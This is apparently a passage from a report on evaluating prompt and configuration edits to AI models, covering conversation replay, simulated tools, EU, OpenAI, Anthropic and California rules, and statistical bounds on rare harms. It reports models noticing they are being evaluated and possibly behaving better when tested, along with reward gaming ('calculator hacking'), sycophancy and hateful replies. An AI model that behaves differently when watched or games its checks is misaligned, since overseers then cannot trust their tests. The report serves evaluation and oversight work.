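| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The standard evaluations were easy to recognize from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The few real conversations that the judge mistook for tests were mostly homework or users trying out what the model could do.

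The match between real and replayed conversations is encouraging, but the first measure is not very demanding, because the user's messages come from the same source in both cases and the judge relied mainly on how those messages looked. The result shows that replayed conversations don't look like exams, but a model might still notice subtler signs, such as a tool that behaves oddly or a system prompt that contradicts earlier replies. Replaying a conversation with an edited prompt could easily create such a contradiction.

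The results for coding agents in September were less reassuring. In the replay of staff coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original work. The original work came from a mix of models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Astra may also mention tests more often in real use, or it may have been better at noticing flaws in the replay. OpenAI still found about 57 percent fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol after removing every task where either model showed this awareness. That makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it recognized a test, although a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

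### Simulating the tools

Replaying an agent is harder than replaying a chat, because each action depends on files, databases and websites that have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased agent work on live systems could also cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model write the tools' responses.

The test used about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI's staff. The simulator had access to the original run, so it could repeat the real result when the agent made the same call. It could also run commands on a copy of the code as it was at the time, search a database of past tool calls and their results, and use some network services in read-only mode.

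A judge model tested realism by comparing the original ending of a run with a replayed one and trying to pick the original. Without the extra help, it picked the replay 11.6 percent of the time. With all four kinds of help, it picked the replay 49.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. GPT-5.4's misbehavior rates in the replays were also close to its real rates in staff use. In the later replay of GPT-6 Astra, a newer judge model picked the replay 42.6 percent of the time, but the lower figure may reflect a better judge rather than a worse simulation.

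The more an edit changes the agent's behavior, the less the simulator can rely on the original run. If the agent makes the same tool calls as before, the simulator can repeat the recorded results, but new calls have no recorded results. In the kettle example, the original run never searched the help center, so the simulator would have to produce the article that misled the assistant. With read access to the real help center, it could supply the right article, and the replay would show the refused refund. Without that access, it might write a more complete article that mentions the 60-day period for damaged goods. The customer in the replay would then get the refund, and the team would miss the problem. A good realism score doesn't rule this out, because a judge might find the invented article realistic.

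### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't use a company's private conversations, and a company launching its first product has none. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people shared in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

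Forecasts based on WildChat conversations had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 percent of cases, which is better than guessing but not reliable enough for a single decision.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, and 95 percent of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The replay reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate, even though the original conversations predate the behavior. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools than for the rest. WildChat contains few tasks involving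 agents or tools, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

Outsiders also have to judge misbehavior without seeing the model's private reasoning, which companies rarely share. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error only from 3.6 to 4.0 across the categories that depend on it, but the error in estimating how often a model concealed its uncertainty roughly tripled.

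Outsiders could use the same data to study prompt edits. For example, anyone with paid access to Claude Haiku 4.5 could run two of its published core prompts on the same WildChat messages. This would probably give a useful estimate of the effect of a broad instruction about tone or formatting. A random sample would contain few questions relevant to the section on children's medicine, so researchers would have to search the collection for them. They could then estimate the section's effect on those questions, but not how often Claude's users ask them.

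## When a configuration change needs a new safety assessment

Replaying a few thousand conversations takes little effort, but a full safety assessment of a frontier model takes weeks and often involves outside experts. A company that edits its prompts every few weeks can't repeat the assessment each time, so it needs a rule for deciding which changes require one. Several laws and company policies contain such rules, but they mostly concern extreme harm, such as help with building biological weapons, rather than faults like the refused refund in the kettle example.

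### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted its safety and security chapter. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling models, start on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

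The chapter names four risks that every provider must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It has two levels of assessment. The provider runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that it sets and justifies in advance. In the full process, the provider identifies the risks, analyzes them, decides whether they are acceptable, and, if they are not, adds safeguards and reassesses. The provider then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

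A provider must complete the full process before it releases a model. It must repeat the process when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its reasons for accepting the risks. The code gives these examples:

- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more computing power per answer. (Propensities are tendencies to behave in certain ways, and affordances are what the model's surroundings let it do.)
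- Its use, or its integration into other systems, has changed or will change materially.
- A condition has come about that the provider had named in advance as invalidating its reasons.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New developments cast serious doubt on the earlier evaluations.

If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, summarizes this duty as applying before a significant update.

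New tools and integrations can therefore require a new assessment if they make a material difference. The examples don't mention system prompts, although the provider must include the system prompt in its Model Report. But editing a prompt can change a model's propensities, and the code doesn't limit what may cause such a change. Adding a line that made a model much more willing to help with cyberattacks could require a full assessment, but a trivial punctuation change would not.

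The duty to reassess thus depends on the edit's effect, which the provider usually doesn't know until it has tested the edit. Under the wording "will change", the provider even has to forecast that effect. This gives providers a reason not to examine their edits closely, because doing so makes them more likely to find grounds for an expensive reassessment. The lighter evaluations reduce the problem, since they take place at the set points whether or not anyone suspects a change. The code also requires providers to monitor their models after release, including in their own products.

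### When an earlier assessment still counts

A provider doesn't have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. For example, a provider that gives a model a web browser could probably reuse its analysis of its protections against weight theft, but it would need new tests of what the model can do in a cyberattack.

The code also has lighter requirements for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The provider compares the model with a reference model that has already completed the full process or was on the market before the code's publication. For the risk in question, it must meet three conditions:

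1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The provider knows of no other difference, including in tools, propensities or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

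Such comparisons apply to a single version of a model, so a version with an edited configuration could qualify. The provider could then skip independent outside evaluations. If the model qualified for every risk, the provider could also skip the updated reports it must otherwise produce every six months on its most capable models.

The benchmark condition is a weak check on prompt edits because it tests for gains in capability. Prompts often change what a model tends to do without changing its abilities, as Gupta and Tanwisuth found with refusals. An edited version could match the reference on every benchmark and still be more likely to give dangerous help. The third condition covers differences in propensities, but only those the provider knows about or could reasonably foresee.

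Evaluations must also match the model's expected use, including its tools and surrounding software. This is sensible, given how much GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score depended on its harness, but it limits how much a provider can reuse earlier results after changing the harness.

The code suggests that evaluation teams need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Haiku 4.5's core prompt in five weeks. Evaluating them one after another, at 20 business days each, would have taken 12 weeks. Fully assessing every edit is therefore unrealistic, and which edits get a full assessment depends almost entirely on how providers interpret "materially".

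### Anthropic, OpenAI and California

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are voluntary policies on the most severe risks. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026 and requires frontier model developers to publish certain information. The table compares their triggers with those in the EU code.

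| Rules | What triggers a new assessment or report | Can a new tool alone do so? | Can a prompt edit alone do so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | A change that materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risks | Yes, if the effect is material | Yes, if the effect is material, but the examples don't mention prompts |
| Anthropic | Release of a significantly more capable model, or internal use of one with significantly greater risks; also a report every 3 to 6 months | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
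| OpenAI | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not covered by existing safeguards | Yes, as a significant new feature | Only if it could raise capability that far or makes the existing reports inapplicable |
| SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Depends on the developer's criteria | Depends on the developer's criteria |

Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its publicly available models, rather than one with each release. Between reports, it publishes an analysis of a single model only in the two cases in the table. A prompt edit could also matter if the prompt is one of the safeguards that a Risk Report describes. Anthropic then has to keep to the description or report noteworthy changes, generally in the next Risk Report. It also promises to try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the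 risk. The public might therefore learn of a weakened safeguard months after the edit.

Regular reports can catch small changes that add up, which triggers can miss. If 20 edits each raised a harmful behavior by half a percentage point, no single edit might seem material, but the total increase would be 10 points. A company can catch this earlier by comparing each new version with the last fully assessed one instead of the version just before it. Longer gaps between reports leave more time for such drift. Anthropic (2026) explains in its policy's version history that in 2024 it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed and lower-quality testing.

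OpenAI comes closer to naming configuration changes. Its framework covers any "significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model", such as new features, if existing reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply as a result. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, decides unclear cases. Many safeguards can carry over from one deployment to another, so OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards.

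These rules may soon change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was on the way. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework to GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

There is a good reason not to reassess these risks after every edit. OpenAI tries to measure the most an attacker could get out of a model, so it tests with the highest settings, the best available harness and a version that almost never refuses. If even that version can't help someone build a weapon, a new line in a support assistant's prompt is very unlikely to change that. The argument is weaker for a model such as Astra, which has dangerous abilities, because its safety depends on safeguards that a configuration change can weaken. OpenAI also treats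 each capability measurement as a lower bound, since better harnesses may later reveal more.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified" and leaves that decision to the companies, but large developers must describe how they make it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's practices under the law and also serves as its public summary for the EU code. OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach, so readers need both documents. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, and it does not require anyone to approve a change before release.

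None of these rules would clearly have required a full assessment of the edits behind the Grok and Claude Code incidents. The length limit in Claude Code made the product slightly worse at coding, which is not a catastrophic risk. Grok's hateful replies are a closer case, because the EU code lists risks from hateful content among the examples that providers must consider, but not among its four named risks. Companies therefore need their own rules for changes that could cause harm that is not catastrophic.

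### Approving a set of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new review if a change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement is a poor fit for AI software, which manufacturers want to keep improving, so Congress authorized predetermined change control plans in 2022. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan together with the device.

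Under the FDA's guidance, a plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results each must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. If a change is in the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. A change outside the plan, or to the plan itself, may need a new review.

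The shop could write such a plan for its support assistant. Suppose the plan lets staff reword the prompt freely, as long as the refund policy stays the same. They must run the old and new prompts on 2,000 recent requests, and the 95 percent range for the change in refusals must stay below a rise of 2 percentage points. If 5 percent of requests change outcome, half in each direction, the range is

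0 ± 1.96 × √(0.05 / 2,000) ≈ ±1.0 point,

so the edit passes. With only 200 requests, the range would be about ±3.1 points and the same edit would fail.

The plan also sets the threshold before anyone wants to release a particular edit. This might have helped OpenAI with its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but only if the plan had included a test for sycophancy.

The harder part is describing the permitted changes. An engineer can describe the retraining of a model that reads X-rays fairly precisely, but the type of a prompt edit is a poor guide to its effect. For example, one of the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's hateful replies was an instruction to match a post's tone, which a plan might have permitted as a "change to tone". A plan for prompts therefore has to rely more on its tests than on its list of permitted edits, and the tests need to include difficult situations as well as typical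 ones. They should also use the complete prompt, since permitted changes can interact.

The EU code requires a provider to state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold. These could include particular configuration changes, such as giving the model access to customers' bank accounts or removing a step in which a person approves its actions. Such a list would specify changes that need a new review, roughly the reverse of an FDA plan, which specifies changes a manufacturer may make without one.

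### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a company tests an edit on 100,000 responses and finds no harmful ones. If the true rate is p and the responses are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test at least 5 percent of the time is

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / 100,000 ≈ 3 / 100,000.

The rule of three is a shortcut for estimating the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of harmful responses, which is about 3/n after n samples with none. With 100,000 such samples, the bound is 3 in 100,000, which would mean 30,000 harmful responses in a billion messages. The true number may be zero, but the test can't confirm it.

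| Clean samples | Upper bound on the rate | Harmful responses this permits in a billion | Cost at 2.25 cents per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million | $22.50 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 | $2,250 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 | $675,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 | $67.5 million |

The cost per response is based on the prices and lengths in the CHIVE example and excludes the cost of the judge. The last row makes no practical sense, since the test would be three times as large as the deployment.

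The bound also assumes that the judge catches every harmful response. If it catches only half, the upper bound doubles to 6 in 100,000. Another strong assumption is that the responses are independent. A team that samples 1,000 prompts 100 times each has 100,000 responses but only 1,000 independent prompts. If some prompts always cause the harm and others never do, the team can conclude only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 prompts cause it.

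The bound applies only to inputs like those in the sample. Suppose hostile threads account for one message in 100,000, and a new tone instruction makes a bot respond harmfully to every one of them. A random sample of 100,000 messages has a 37 percent chance of containing no hostile threads. If the sample contains none, the instruction would pass the test and then produce about 10,000 harmful replies in a billion messages.

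In this case, a small targeted test is much better than a large random one. Testing 300 hostile threads would expose the problem at once. If the edit were harmless and all 300 replies were clean, the upper bound on the rate of harmful replies to hostile threads would be 1 percent, or about 100 harmful replies among the 10,000 such threads in a billion messages. But the team has to know to test hostile threads, and the result doesn't cover other kinds of input. As with replay, a clean result can also mislead if the test setup differs from the product or the model recognizes the test.

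### Extrapolating to rare behaviors

A test that only records whether each response was harmful discards information about near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to estimate risks in deployments much larger than the tests.

For each prompt, the researchers estimated the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's response shows the harmful behavior, which can be tiny. If the behavior is writing one particular dangerous text, a program can calculate p without sampling by multiplying the model's probabilities for each successive token. If the behavior can take many forms, researchers have to sample responses to each prompt repeatedly, and this can't detect very small probabilities.

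The researchers then looked at the most dangerous prompts in the sample. They converted each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, the highest scores often follow a simple pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line. The researchers fitted this line to the highest scores in the sample and extended it to find the score that only one prompt in a million, for example, would exceed.

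In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the worst prompt by about the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Continuing the pattern gives these forecasts:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
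|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

Sampling one response to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly reveal no danger. But the extrapolation indicates that at least one of a million prompts will probably be fairly dangerous, especially if users send it repeatedly.

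Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against sets of prompts up to about 1,000 times larger than the test set. For requests for dangerous chemical information, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. This is impressive for events that never occurred in the test, but with a forecast of 100 harmful responses, the actual number could easily be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Small errors in the slope also matter. If the factor in the example were 0.8 instead of 0.75, the forecast for a million prompts would be 1 in 1,200, and if it were 0.7, 1 in 114.

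The method assumes that test prompts come from the same source as real ones, which isn't true when attackers search for prompts that work. The method also assumes that the straight line continues, but the scores would not reflect a separate group of dangerous inputs missing from the sample, such as the hostile threads. Scale is also a problem, because extrapolating by three orders of magnitude takes a test of 1,000 prompts to a million, and a billion messages is a thousand times more than that.

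The method used by Jones and colleagues forecasts how risk changes with scale. It can't predict the effect of an edit in advance, because researchers have to measure the elicitation probabilities with the new configuration. A team could fit the forecast line for the old and new prompts on the same inputs and compare the two. If the highest elicitation probabilities rose under the new prompt, the comparison could reveal a growing risk before any harmful response appeared. Jones and colleagues did not test the method on prompt edits, so nobody knows how small a difference between two prompts it could detect.

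### Letting forecasts decide what to test

Full tests are expensive, so a company might use forecasts to decide which edits get one. Suppose it makes 1,000 edits, of which 20 are harmful. A screen, such as a model that reads each edit, flags 80 percent of the harmful edits (16) and 10 percent of the harmless ones (98), so 114 edits go to full testing. The other 886, including 4 harmful ones, go straight to users.

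The screen is most useful when the company can't run a full test on every edit. If it spread the runs for 114 full tests over all 1,000 edits, each edit would get about a ninth of the runs in a full test. The smallest effect a test could reliably detect would then be about three times as large, for example a 9-point rise in refusals instead of a 3-point one. Concentrating the runs on flagged edits makes better use of them, since 14 percent of flagged edits are harmful, compared with 2 percent of all edits.

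| Method | Full tests | Harmful edits released without a full test |
|---|---|---|
| Test every edit | 1,000 | 0 |
| Test 114 edits at random | 114 | About 18 |
| Use the screen | 114 | 4 |
| Use a screen as accurate as Opus 4.8 on CHIVE's edits | About 270 | About 5 |

The last row uses the accuracy that Karvonen and colleagues measured for edits with large effects on behaviors already described to the predictor. The 80 percent in the example is optimistic. GPT-5.4 missed most of the regressions caused by its own edits to an agent, and a screen that missed harmful edits at the same rate would let through about 18 of the 20.

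Whether four missed edits are acceptable depends on the harm they do. The screen avoids 886 full tests, or about 220 for each harmful edit it misses. If a full test costs $5,000 and catches every harmful edit, the screen saves money as long as a missed edit does less than about $1.1 million of damage on average. The screen may be worth using for a shop's support assistant, but relying on it would be reckless where an edit could help someone carry out a serious attack.

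The main objection is that the company never examines the edits that pass the screen. It tested the 114 flagged edits and found 16 harmful ones, but its records would be the same whether there were 20 harmful edits in total or 40. The company could therefore stay confident in the screen for a long time while missing most of the harmful edits.

Random checks of unflagged edits can help, but only if they cover many edits. If the company fully tested 44 of the 886, it would have only an 18 percent chance of finding any of the 4 harmful ones. If all 44 results were clean, there could still be more than 50 harmful edits among the 886. With 300 clean results, the company could rule out more than about seven harmful edits, but it would have run more tests on unflagged edits than on flagged ones. Monitoring after release provides further evidence, but only after users have met the problem.

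The misses are also likely to be systematic. A screen that reads text will tend to miss edits that look harmless, such as Grok's tone instruction, and human reviewers will often miss the same ones. Automated prompt writing could make this worse, because a program that keeps rewriting a prompt until it passes the screen may end up with an unsafe version that the screen fails to flag.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the company would do without the screen. If it now tests every edit, 886 of them would lose that test under the screen. If it tests only the edits that worry an engineer, using the screen to add to that list can only find more problems, provided that nobody treats an unflagged edit as safe. The safest approach is to use forecasts to add tests but never to cancel them. Every edit would get a short regression test, and some changes would always get a full one, including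 new tools that can take irreversible actions, edits to safety instructions and changes to the code that assembles the prompt.

The EU code's lighter evaluations already work somewhat like the first stage of such a system, because their results can lead to a full assessment. But they measure the model's behavior instead of predicting it from the text of an edit. Even so, if a provider's own screen predicts that an edit will make a model materially more dangerous, the provider will find it hard to argue under the code that it had no reasonable grounds to reassess the risk.
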